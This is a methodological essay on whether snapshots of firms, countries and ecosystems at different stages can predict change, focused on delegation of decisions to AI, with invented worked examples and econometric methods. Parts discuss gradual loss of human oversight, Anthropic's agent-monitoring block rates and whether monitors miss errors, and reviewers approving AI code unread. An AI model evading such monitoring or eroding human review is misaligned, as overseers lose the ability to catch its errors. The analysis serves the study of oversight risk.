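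A better test would record the same people frequently, both while they are stable and before a relapse, so that researchers could compare each person with others and with their own baseline. More group comparisons will not resolve the question. *Measuring resilience prospectively as the speed of affect recovery in daily life*, a later comparison between people, calls reproducing its findings in individuals an important next step. Helmich and colleagues also suggest repeatedly provoking small emotional reactions and timing the recovery. If recovery slowed in people who later relapsed but not in people who stayed well, that would support the idea that slowing occurs within individuals before relapse. If recovery had always been slow in those who relapsed, a lasting difference between people would be the better explanation.

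### Forest and savanna as one landscape

Ecologists have also inferred tipping points from how states are distributed across many places at one time. Hirota, Holmgren and colleagues (2011), in *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, analysed tree cover across Africa, Australia and South America. They concluded that forest, savanna and treeless land are alternative stable states, and that rainfall affects how easily a place tips from one to another.

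The inference uses a stability landscape, in which valleys represent stable states and a ridge between two valleys represents the tipping point. Let x be tree cover and U(x) the height of the landscape. Tree cover moves downhill while random shocks of strength σ push it around:

dx = −U′(x)dt + σ dW

If the landscape stays fixed for long enough, the share of time that a place spends near each value of x settles into a distribution p(x), and

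U(x) = −(σ²/2) · ln p(x) + constant

Common values of tree cover become valleys and rare values become ridges. For example, if places with 20% and 80% cover are each eight times as common as places with 60% cover, the ridge at 60% is about σ² higher than the valleys.

The formula describes one place over a long time, so applying it to many places on one date assumes that they all share the same landscape. A snapshot can show which valley is deeper only if the places have also crossed between valleys often, which the settled lakes have not.

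The main objection is that different places may have different landscapes. Suppose half of them have deep, moist soil that supports 80% tree cover, and the other half have thin soil that supports 20%. Each place has a single valley and cannot tip, but the snapshot has two peaks, and the formula would turn the gap between them into a ridge. Differences in climate can produce the same pattern, and so can people clearing some areas for crops or pasture while leaving others as forest.

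Comparing places with similar rainfall answers part of this objection. The length of the dry season, soils and land use remain possible explanations, though researchers can narrow the comparison by matching soils or leaving out farmland. Fire is harder to control for because it may be what maintains the two states. Grass in an open savanna fuels fires that kill young trees, while a closed forest shades out the grass and so rarely burns. If researchers compared only places that burn equally often, they might remove the process they were looking for.

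This feedback is also the best reply to the objection, because it explains how two places with the same soil and climate could stay different. But a plausible mechanism is not enough to show that a particular place has two stable states, or where its threshold lies. Helmich and colleagues, writing about mental health, treat two peaks in a distribution as only one of several signs that a system has tipping points. Another is hysteresis, where a system that has tipped does not go back to its earlier state when conditions return to what they were.

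A test for hysteresis has to follow one place over time. If people kept fire out of a savanna until it became forest, and it remained forest after they let fire return, that would be good evidence that the place can support both. If it went back to savanna, the place might have only one stable state, or people might have let fire return before the trees had shaded out the grass.

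## Can firms and countries at different stages of AI delegation stand in for one another?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society's main systems in small steps, without any single transformative advance in AI. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe even if each step follows from ordinary incentives, and they call for more research and data collection. If the loss is gradual, firms and countries that have delegated more to AI might show what will later happen to those that have delegated less.

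*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. A forecaster who expects firms or countries that delegate little to AI to become like today's heavy delegators similarly assumes that delegation will keep increasing, but either may stop partway or hand decisions back to people.

### Using AI and handing it decisions

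An accountant who has a chatbot polish an email and a lender whose software approves loans without human review both use AI, but only the lender has delegated an important decision. The main American survey of business AI use counts them the same way because its question covers AI use in any business function. Between 17 and 20% of firms reported such use from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

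Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes measures that come closer to delegation. The June 2026 edition of its Economic Index counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a whole task with little or no further input (Anthropic, 2026). It also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. For its own research, Anthropic uses a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at the fourth level, AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

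| Measure | What it describes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Business AI use | A firm | Any use of AI in any business function, yes or no |
| Automation share | A person's or country's conversations | Share in which Claude gets a whole task with little further input |
| AI autonomy | A conversation | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 |
| Share that AI leads | A company's AI research | Share of the work at AL4 |

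Automation share and autonomy can rank the same units differently. Someone who sends Claude document after document to translate has a high automation share, but Anthropic finds that translation leaves Claude little to decide. Autonomy is the more relevant measure for a warning about lost control.

The choice of unit also matters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, distinguishes AI use by firms, by business functions within firms, and in workers' tasks. It reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The average firm that used AI therefore had about twice as many employees as the average firm that did not, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing large firms with small ones.

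The outcome should be something that would get worse if people were losing control, such as the share of AI errors that staff catch, or the time a team needs to resume work when the AI fails. Public data on these are scarce. Anthropic discloses that its monitoring system blocked one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August 2026. But a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, so such rates would be hard to compare between firms.

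In the June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people who delegated more were as likely as others to report learning more with AI. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether a person learns less after starting to delegate more.

### A firm that starts in 2026 gets 2026 models

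New models are a period effect, but they also separate firms by start date, because a firm that starts in 2026 never has to work with the models of 2023. One benchmark tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. A research group that delegated this kind of check in 2024 would have had to redo about four in five, while a group that started after the improvement would have had few to redo, at least on papers like those in the benchmark. If the first group now checks AI work carefully, it may have learned to do so from failures that the second group will never encounter.

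A survey of firms that now delegate 40% of their decisions mostly covers firms that got there with older tools. Firms that start later might check AI decisions less because their tools rarely make obvious mistakes, or check them better because they can buy monitoring software that didn't exist in 2023. The survey could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate how well later firms will check.

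The pace of improvement has changed too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. The straight-line model of stage, calendar date and start date assumed that each calendar year has the same effect, so a correction estimated from the years before 2024 would probably be too small for the years after.

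Products change along with models, and the product can affect how much people delegate. When people used ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to write a blog post, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out long tasks with few interruptions, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Across all tasks, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of output. Among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

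A firm may therefore delegate more because it started when such products were on sale, regardless of its character or experience. But people choose which product to use, and those who choose Claude Code may already have been keener to delegate. Since comparing products also means comparing different users, following people who switch products would be a better test.

### A stage that lasts five weeks

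Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise faster.

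A rise of 25 percentage points in six months is about 4 points a month. If an analyst sorted firms into bands 5 points wide, Anthropic would have passed through each band in about five weeks on average. That is too short to measure how a firm recovers from a disturbance if recovery takes a month. A yearly survey could miss most of the bands.

Other firms move much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI changed by only a few percentage points in the six months to May 2026, and use rose among firms with at least 20 employees. These differences in speed could widen the gap between firms even if recovery does not slow.

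A weakness of Anthropic's figures is that its own models made the ratings, using internal messages and documents. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If two companies used different models as raters, some of the difference between their figures could come from the raters.

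Asking staff instead has problems too. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI systems, reviewed a survey of model use in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had earlier found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR later studied Anthropic from the inside. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly to AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

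This outcome can't be read off the share of work that AI leads. Suppose 26% of the work suddenly took no time and the rest went on as before, one task after another. The whole would take 74% as long, which is a speed-up of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

METR's central estimate is much larger, most likely because AI also speeds up work that people still lead. Two firms with the same share of AI-led work could therefore differ a good deal in how much they depend on AI.

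### When the question changes

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any business function". Measured adoption nearly doubled, from about 10% to 18%, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* by Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. Ramp argues that the old wording missed firms that used AI in finance, sales or customer service.

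If the two series were joined, adoption would appear to jump by about 8 percentage points at once, like a system passing a tipping point. The change in the survey's wording could produce that jump without any change in firms' behavior. Poleg charts the two wordings separately and warns against reading the break as pure growth, although use was already rising before it.

The change in wording can also reorder firms within a snapshot. A bank that used AI only to answer customers could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December, while a manufacturer that used it on the production line would have answered yes both times. Under the old wording, the bank seemed to have started later than the manufacturer, even if it had used AI for longer.

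Firms' own plans can be used to check adoption forecasts without comparing firms. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this. Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. By early May 2026 the share had not passed 20%, though some of those firms still had time to start. Asking a firm what it plans to do may predict its adoption better than assuming it will copy another firm, at least over six months and for the yes-or-no question of whether it will use AI. These plans don't measure how many decisions the firm will hand over to AI.

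### Firms that start early, give up or share a supplier

Urwin (2026), in *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, describes an earlier Economic Index finding that experienced Claude users automate tasks more successfully than newcomers. Urwin takes this as a reason for tech workers to get comfortable with AI, which makes sense if experience causes the success. But Anthropic's June report describes early adopters as highly technical and says the most recent users apply Claude to lower-paid work, so the experienced users may have been better at automating tasks from the start.

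Adjusting for how long people have used Claude can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of when they started, because in a single snapshot the length of use determines the start date. Comparing newcomers in 2024 with newcomers in 2026 would help, but the two groups used different models.

With AI, selective loss can occur even when a firm stays in the survey population. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) states that the survey represents employer businesses outside farming, so a firm that closes leaves the population. A firm that tries AI, suffers a serious failure and gives up remains in it, but answers that it does not use AI and so looks the same as a firm that has never started.

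Suppose 100 of 200 similar firms adopt AI, and 20 of the adopters lose important customers because of AI errors and then stop using it. A later survey would find 80 users, none of whom had lost customers this way, and 120 non-users, 20 of whom had. Using AI would appear to protect firms from the harm it caused. Asking firms about past use would reveal the mistake. Anthropic's survey has a similar gap because it leaves out people with fewer than five sessions during the weeks studied, and that group may include some who gave up.

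The firms that remain often depend on the same few suppliers. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute, places the leading models of four companies within 25 points of one another on a ranking based on human votes. On this scale, a 25-point lead means people prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. Firms can therefore switch suppliers without losing much quality, but most that want a top model have only a handful of suppliers to choose from.

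A supplier's problems hit all its customers at once. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 as the leading model but noted that it was unavailable. Firms that had built their work around that model would all have had to change their plans on the same day. If a model fails completely, a firm that delegates 10% of its decisions to it has to make that 10% by hand, while a firm that delegates 60% has to make 60%. The spread in backlogs across firms would jump even though no firm had become slower to recover.

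Shared suppliers also reduce how much a large survey can teach. Let N be the number of firms, m the number per supplier, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two firms with the same supplier. For estimating an average, the survey is worth only

effective number of firms = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 100 firms, four suppliers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of firms is about 17. Adding more firms that use the same four suppliers could never raise it above 20.

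### Countries that use Claude more but automate less

For countries, the Economic Index provides both a comparison across units and some evidence of change over time. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic measured use with an index:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index correlated strongly with income. Anthropic also found that people in lower-income economies use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. The June 2026 edition repeats this finding.

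Together these results suggest that countries with more use per person automate less. They do not prove it, because two correlations do not determine the third. If use had a correlation of 0.8 with income, and automation one of −0.4, the correlation between use and automation could lie anywhere from −0.87 to 0.23, though a negative value is more likely. A forecaster who treated rich countries as the future of poor ones would then expect people in Nigeria to automate less as Claude spread there.

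At first, the change in automation over time appeared to have the opposite sign from the pattern across countries, as in the example of the three invented firms. Briefly's summary of the September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index* reports that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Automated use as a whole overtook collaborative use for the first time.

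iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that by November 2025, collaborative use was again more common among consumers, while businesses that connected Claude to their own software more often used it to automate tasks. This does not necessarily mean that people were delegating less overall. Suppose 45 of 100 chat sessions are automated, and 30 of those 45 move to a separate tool such as Claude Code. The automated share of the remaining chats falls from 45% to about 21%, even though people delegate as much as before.

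Anthropic's June 2026 report says that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. This makes a continued rise in delegation plausible, but the report can't simply extend the earlier series because it combines chat with Cowork for many results and samples usage every day instead of over seven days.

The opposite signs are a reason to distrust the forecast for Nigeria, but they don't refute it. The rise from 27 to 39% is for all users together, so it could come partly from new users or from a changing mix of countries. A proper comparison would follow automation within each country, using the same products and definitions throughout. The index is also unsuitable for measuring a country's stage over time because it is relative, so every score would stay the same if every country doubled its use of Claude.

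Country differences may also reflect who uses Claude rather than how far a country has progressed. The November data showed that poorer countries used it more for academic work. Adjusting for tasks removes some of this effect, but the few users in a low-use country may still differ from the many in a high-use one. Income and democracy are correlated across countries for reasons that go back centuries, and some of the same historical differences could easily affect AI use.

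### No one can stand in for the leader

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls Anthropic a possible "leading indicator" of how AI will change work across the economy. This is a space-for-time substitution with a single advanced unit. By August 2026, hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Other firms may follow, but Anthropic also makes the technology and much of its work is programming, so a hospital that reached the same ratio of agent hours to staff hours might hire differently.

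Wilmers and colleagues have stronger evidence about Anthropic's own employees. When they followed the same employee over time, output rose as that person adopted new AI tools. Lasting differences between employees can't explain this increase. But better models arrived during the same months and might explain it, unless the comparison also includes colleagues who adopted the tools at other times.

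Anthropic has no firm at a later stage to compare itself with. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that the company measured, so its figures contain no example of full autonomy. A snapshot of less advanced firms could still show what happens when AI leads 5, 10 or 20% of the work. But if recovery collapses only once AI leads 60%, a survey in which no firm has passed 30% can't reveal that threshold, however many firms take part.

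Extending Anthropic's own trajectory doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which curve is chosen. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches about 92%.

Knowing a mechanism can sometimes let us predict beyond the range of either curve. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. If each person's agents produced twice as much and people read no faster, reading it all would take the whole week. To do any other work, people would have to leave some of it unread. We can predict this even though no firm has been observed at that stage. Whether people would then miss serious errors depends on the monitoring tools that Anthropic's staff are now building.

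Outsiders may also be unable to see the most advanced unit clearly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Followers trying to learn from the leader's experience must therefore rely largely on METR's conclusions.

### Why firms can't stand in for a society

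Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, in which firms, governments and other institutions affect one another. A firm that gets into trouble with AI can often hire people who still know how to do the work, call in auditors or go to court. This outside help weakens if other firms, auditors and courts have delegated the same skills to AI.

A simple model shows how a snapshot of firms can miss this. Let d be the share of decisions that one firm delegates, D the average share across all firms, and λ the firm's recovery rate:

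λ = r(1 − d) + h(1 − D)

The first term is recovery through the firm's own staff, and the second is help from outside. D is the same for every firm in a snapshot, so we can estimate r but not h by comparing firms.

If r = 0.2 and h = 0.6 per month and average delegation is 20%, a firm that delegates 10% has a recovery rate of 0.66 per month, and one that delegates 60% has a rate of 0.56. A disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in about 1.5 months in the first firm and 1.8 months in the second. If all firms moved to 60%, the rate would fall to 0.32 and the time would rise to 3.1 months. An analyst who compared only the first two firms would miss this larger effect and conclude that moving to 60% slows a firm's recovery only slightly.

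Even an experiment that randomly chose a few firms to delegate more would give the misleading answer, because it would barely change D. The numbers are invented, and the outside effect could also be favourable. Widespread delegation might, for example, lead to better auditing tools or more people trained to supervise AI. Still, the model shows that data on individual firms can look reassuring whether the wider effect is harmful or helpful.

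Countries suit this question better than firms because they contain their own institutions. However, there are fewer than two hundred countries, they differ in many ways, and they buy from the same AI companies. If the danger lies in dependence between countries, comparing countries would miss it for the same reason that comparing firms misses dependence between firms in the same country.

### Where the comparison is reasonable

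Suppose a company that owns sixty similar dental clinics introduces one AI system for scheduling and billing over three months. The order of installation depends on when a technician is free, so the first clinics are no keener on AI than the last. All the clinics use the same version. At the end of the three months, the company compares clinics in their second week with clinics in their tenth to predict how often staff will correct the system's decisions as they get used to it.

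Here the units are alike, and differences in start date can make little difference to the results. In the earlier invented example, better tools added 4 percentage points to delegation each calendar year. They would add 1 point over three months, compared with 12 points between firms that started three years apart. Staff can also change within days how often they correct the system, which fits Banet and Trexler's view that space-for-time substitution works best where responses are fast.

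The company would still have to include clinics that switched the system off, and to check whether the supplier had changed the underlying model partway through. If it had, the company could compare clinics only within the period before the change or within the period after it. The forecast would cover the first ten weeks of using this system in clinics like these. The clinic that started last could use it to predict the next month, but it could not show whether receptionists forget how to run a schedule by hand after five years.

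## How can the substitution be tested before a warning relies on it?

The dental clinics are alike and started within weeks of one another, which are good reasons to trust a comparison between them. Most surveys of firms lack those reasons, so the analyst needs evidence that one group's present predicts another group's future. The cheapest test is to survey the same firms again, and the most expensive is to collect long records of firms that did and did not run into trouble and check whether the warning came before the trouble.

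### Survey the same firms a year later

In this invented example, an analyst groups firms by how long they have delegated decisions to AI and records the average share of decisions each group delegates. The snapshot implies that each group will reach the next group's level after another year.

| Years of delegation at first survey | First survey | Forecast for next year | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
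| 1 | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| 2 | 18% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 41% |
| 4 | 45% | none | not used |

The analyst scores the forecasts by squaring the three errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This root-mean-square error is 3.7 points, compared with 12.8 for a forecast of no change, so the snapshot can serve as a rough guide to levels.

A forecast of no change is a weak baseline when every group is delegating more. A stronger baseline adds 11.7 points, the average yearly step in the snapshot, to every group. Its error is only 2.0 points, so using the separate steps instead of their average made the forecast less accurate.

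A warning may depend on those differences. In the snapshot, the yearly gains grow from 8 to 12 to 15 points, so delegation seems to speed up with experience. The firms actually gained 12, 15 and 11 points, and the most experienced firms gained the least. A warning that delegation accelerates after the third year fails this test, even though the snapshot's levels were about right.

The shape is also harder to measure than the levels. If the standard deviation of yearly changes across firms is 10 points and each group has 25 firms, the difference between two groups' average gains has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the slowdown from 15 to 11 could be chance. With 100 firms in each group, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

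The second survey must include firms that have stopped delegating. Suppose these firms make up a tenth of the third group and count as 0% in its average of 41%. Leaving them out would raise the average to 45.6%, and the forecast of 45% would look almost perfect.

Firms that began after the first survey provide another check. If they average 16% after their first year, compared with 10% for first-year firms in the first survey, then the calendar date or the start date affects delegation. Firms with two years of experience also delegate more than such firms did a year earlier, 22% compared with 18%. At one, two, three and four years of experience, the differences between the surveys are +6, +4, +3 and −4 points. Straight-line effects of date and start date would produce the same difference at every stage, so no single correction would fix this snapshot.

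Even a snapshot that passed the test on both levels and shape would have predicted only one year of change. The test joins three one-year steps taken by different firms, so it follows no firm from one year of experience to four. The year between surveys may have been unusual, as with any single resurvey. Individual firms may also change in ways the averages don't show.

### Estimate both slopes in one regression

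The same two surveys can show whether a relationship between variables holds within firms. Let xᵢₜ be delegation in firm i at survey t, x̄ᵢ that firm's average over all surveys, and Y the outcome, such as the share of decisions that staff review. The regression is

Yᵢₜ = a + W·(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + B·x̄ᵢ + eᵢₜ

where a is a constant and e is the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. W describes how the outcome changes when a firm delegates more than its own average. B describes how the outcome differs between firms with different averages. Rearranging the equation gives a direct test:

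Yᵢₜ = a + W·xᵢₜ + (B − W)·x̄ᵢ + eᵢₜ

The coefficient on x̄ᵢ is the difference between the two slopes, and its standard error shows how precisely that difference is estimated. The standard error must account for the dependence among measurements of the same firm.

For the three invented firms A, B and C, average delegation is 15, 35 and 55%, and average review is 55, 65 and 75%. The between-firm slope B is therefore 0.5, while the within-firm slope W is −1, a gap of 1.5. A single line through all six observations had a slope of 0.37 because only 8.6% of the variation in delegation was within firms, which makes the pooled slope 0.086 × (−1) + 0.914 × 0.5.

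A small gap counts as a pass only if the test could have detected a large one. If the estimated gap is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.6, the slopes could easily have opposite signs. Having only a few surveys of each firm also makes the slopes look too similar, because a firm's average over two dates still contains some of its short-term fluctuation. Suppose lasting differences and independent fluctuations each account for half of the variance in delegation, and the true slopes are 0.5 between lasting levels and −1 within firms. The estimate of B from two surveys would then be about zero.

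Adding a term for each survey date removes influences that affect all firms equally. This works only if firms change by different amounts, and the three invented firms all changed by the same amount.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company that wanted to double its engineers' output with AI. They counted pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for review. Before using AI, early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing users with non-users would have made much of that difference look like an effect of the tools. Output rose by about 12% relative to each developer's own past when AI use began, and it kept growing as use accumulated.

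Their study also shows why the choice of outcome matters. The company reached its target after ten months, but pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Fixes and reversals of earlier changes did not become more common. An analyst worried about lost oversight would have found little to warn about in the output figures but more in the code review records.

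Equal slopes within and between firms would support using a snapshot to predict the average change within a firm, but they would not show that delegation causes that change. The long-run forecast could still hold if the slopes differ, because part of the gap may be due to firms adjusting slowly.

### Compare firms that started at different dates

With several years of data, an analyst can check whether firms that started in 2024 and firms that started in 2026 follow the same path. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, call effects "stationary" if they depend only on the time since the start and are the same for every start group. This condition is very close to what a chronosequence needs. It is different from stationarity in one unit's record.

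The traditional method is a pooled regression called two-way fixed effects. It estimates a separate level for each firm, a separate effect for each date, and a single effect of delegation for all firms that have started delegating. An invented example shows how it can go wrong. Delegation adds 2 customer complaints a month during a firm's first year of delegation and 10 a month during its second. One group of firms starts in year 2 and an equally large group starts in year 3, and nothing else affects complaints.

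| Extra complaints a month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Late starters | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Between years 1 and 2, complaints rise by 2 among the early starters and not at all among the late ones, which correctly gives an effect of 2. Between years 2 and 3, the regression uses the early starters as the comparison for the late ones. Complaints rise by 2 among the late starters and by 8 among the early ones, which gives 2 − 8 = −6. The pooled estimate is the average of the two, −2, so delegation appears to reduce complaints even though it raised them in every firm.

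*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls such contrasts between new and earlier starters "forbidden comparisons". In this example the two groups follow the same path, so estimating a separate effect for each year since the start would solve the problem. If the paths differ, that solution fails too. Abraham and Sun show that the estimate for one year can then absorb effects from other years, and that estimates for the years before the start can show a trend that never existed.

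Abraham and Sun show how a pooled regression can mislead, using survey data on 2,813 older Americans who went to hospital. The pooled regression suggested that a hospital stay lowered people's own medical spending and raised their earnings. Abraham and Sun then grouped people by when they went to hospital, estimated the effect for each group at each time since the stay, and averaged the groups in proportion to their size. These estimates showed spending going up and earnings going down, which is far more plausible.

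Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, build their estimator from similar pieces. For the firms that start at date g, the effect at a later date t is

effect(g, t) = change in Y from g − 1 to t among these firms − the same change among firms that never start

If every firm starts eventually, firms that have not yet started can serve as the comparison group in place of firms that never start. A firm that has not started has no stage, so its changes can show the effect of the calendar date. Subtracting those changes from the changes in firms that have started can then separate the effect of stage from the effect of date, which snapshots and trajectories alone could not do.

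The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed equally without delegation, an assumption known as parallel trends. AI strains this assumption because a new model directly affects only the firms that use it. The subtraction therefore leaves the model's effect in, unlike the effect of a recession, which affects firms with and without AI. The model's effect would show up as a difference between firms that started in different years, compared at the same stage. For example, first-year effects might be larger for firms that started in 2026 than for those that started in 2024.

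Averaging the groups too early can hide such differences. Callaway and Sant'Anna describe a case in which the effect shrinks over time in every group but the pooled curve rises. This happens because the groups that start first have the largest effects and are the only ones observed for long. The following numbers are invented to match their description.

| Start | First year | Second year | Third year |
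|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 7 | 6 | not yet observed |
| Year 4 | 2 | not yet observed | not yet observed |
| Average of all available groups | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Average of the first two groups only | 9.5 | 8.5 | not available |

The average of whichever groups are available rises from 7 to 10. If the analyst keeps the same two groups throughout, the average falls from 9.5 to 8.5, and it also falls within each group. This makes the curve shorter, because the third year is known for only one group.

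Early adopters of AI differ from later ones. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the first American public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger, more highly valued and more reliant on intangible assets than others. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) uses synthetic data, in which the true effects are known, to show how estimates become less precise in the years after adoption. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method recovered the initial dip in productivity almost exactly, but the standard error grew from 0.003 in the year of adoption to 0.013 five years later, when only the earliest adopters were left to measure.

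#### How often the pooled regression misleads

In theory, pooled regressions can give estimates with the wrong sign, but they usually don't. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The pooled estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from newer methods. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with an averaging method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and in 12.0% with imputation, which uses data from before treatment to predict what would have happened without it. Many of these changes were between estimates too imprecise to tell apart. The newer methods also had larger standard errors, by 40% on average for averaging and 9% for imputation.

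Business research, which is closer to AI delegation, gives more cause for concern. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied Hull's procedure to 355 results from 40 papers. The correlations were 0.61 for averaging and 0.70 for imputation, and the sign changed in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons, respectively. Disagreement was most common where units entered and left the data, where every unit eventually started, and in a few individual papers. With so few papers, a single paper can noticeably shift the overall figures.

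Surveys of AI use may well have both of those features, since firms close or give up and those without AI become scarcer. Neither review shows which estimate was right when two disagreed, because newer methods also fail if trends are not parallel. The pooled regression may be good enough for a rough average effect, but it can't test the substitution because it assumes that start groups share the same effects. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) offers simple tests of whether paths differ between groups, though with few firms, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

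#### Start dates and the reasons behind them

The comparison also needs accurate start dates. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) warns that wrong dates, and changes that units make in anticipation, can invalidate even methods designed for units that start at different times. Both problems are likely with AI. Employees may use a chatbot for a year before the firm buys a licence, or managers may stop hiring reviewers once they have ordered the software. Callaway and Sant'Anna also assume that a unit that has started never stops. Deleting firms that went back to human decisions would satisfy this assumption only nominally, and it would remove the failures from the data.

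The comparison is much more convincing when something unrelated to the outcome sets the timing, as the technician's calendar did in the dental clinics. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the date of each firm's first scheduled contract review with the software platform GitHub after GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot. Firms could reconsider their contracts at this review, which came at different times for different firms, and the study compares those that had reached it with those that had not. The comparison still relies on the assumption that firms did not change their hiring as the review approached.

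Comparing trends before the start partly tests whether the groups are comparable. When Callaway and Sant'Anna studied how minimum wages affected teenage employment, they found evidence against parallel trends, even after adjusting for differences between places, and advised readers to interpret the results with care. If several start groups follow the same path and had similar trends beforehand, the substitution is well supported for the years they have in common. A group that starts later with a different kind of AI could still depart from that path.

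### Measure how much structure people or firms share

Two methods from psychology test whether the relationships among many variables are the same across units as within each unit over time. Both normally use repeated measurements of many units. For firms, the variables might be delegation, review, errors and the time staff need to resume work after an AI failure.

Ergodic subspace analysis looks for combinations of variables that vary about equally between and within units. von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, illustrate the idea with typing. As with the test-takers, speed and accuracy go together across people but trade off within each person, with assumed correlations of 0.5 and −0.5. The method gives each combination a score:

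score = (variance between units − variance within units) / (variance between units + variance within units)

If speed and accuracy each have a variance of 1 both between and within people, their sum has a variance of 3 between people and 1 within a person, so its score is 0.5. Their difference has a variance of 1 between people and 3 within a person, so its score is −0.5. A combination scores 1 if it varies only between people and −1 if it varies only within them. Von Oertzen and colleagues suggest treating scores from −0.1 to 0.1 as ergodic, but stress that no cutoff suits every purpose.

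They applied this to the daily tests of mental abilities that Schmiedek and colleagues analysed. After they removed slow trends, two of the nine combinations varied mainly between people, four mainly within them, and three about equally. The general factor *g* scored 0.314, which means it was more prominent between people but also present within them. The method can therefore identify which parts of a group pattern might carry over to individuals, whereas a simple test of ergodicity would only reject the pattern as a whole.

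In simulations, the precision of the scores depended much more on the number of people than on the number of occasions, and using more than 25 occasions improved it only slightly. That helps a researcher who can survey many firms but not often, although 25 quarterly surveys would still take six years.

A score near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. The usual calculation averages the within-unit relationships across all units, so opposite relationships can cancel out, as with the schoolchildren. The score also ignores the order of the measurements. Shuffling each firm's record would leave the score unchanged but could destroy the autocorrelation, so the score does not measure how quickly firms recover.

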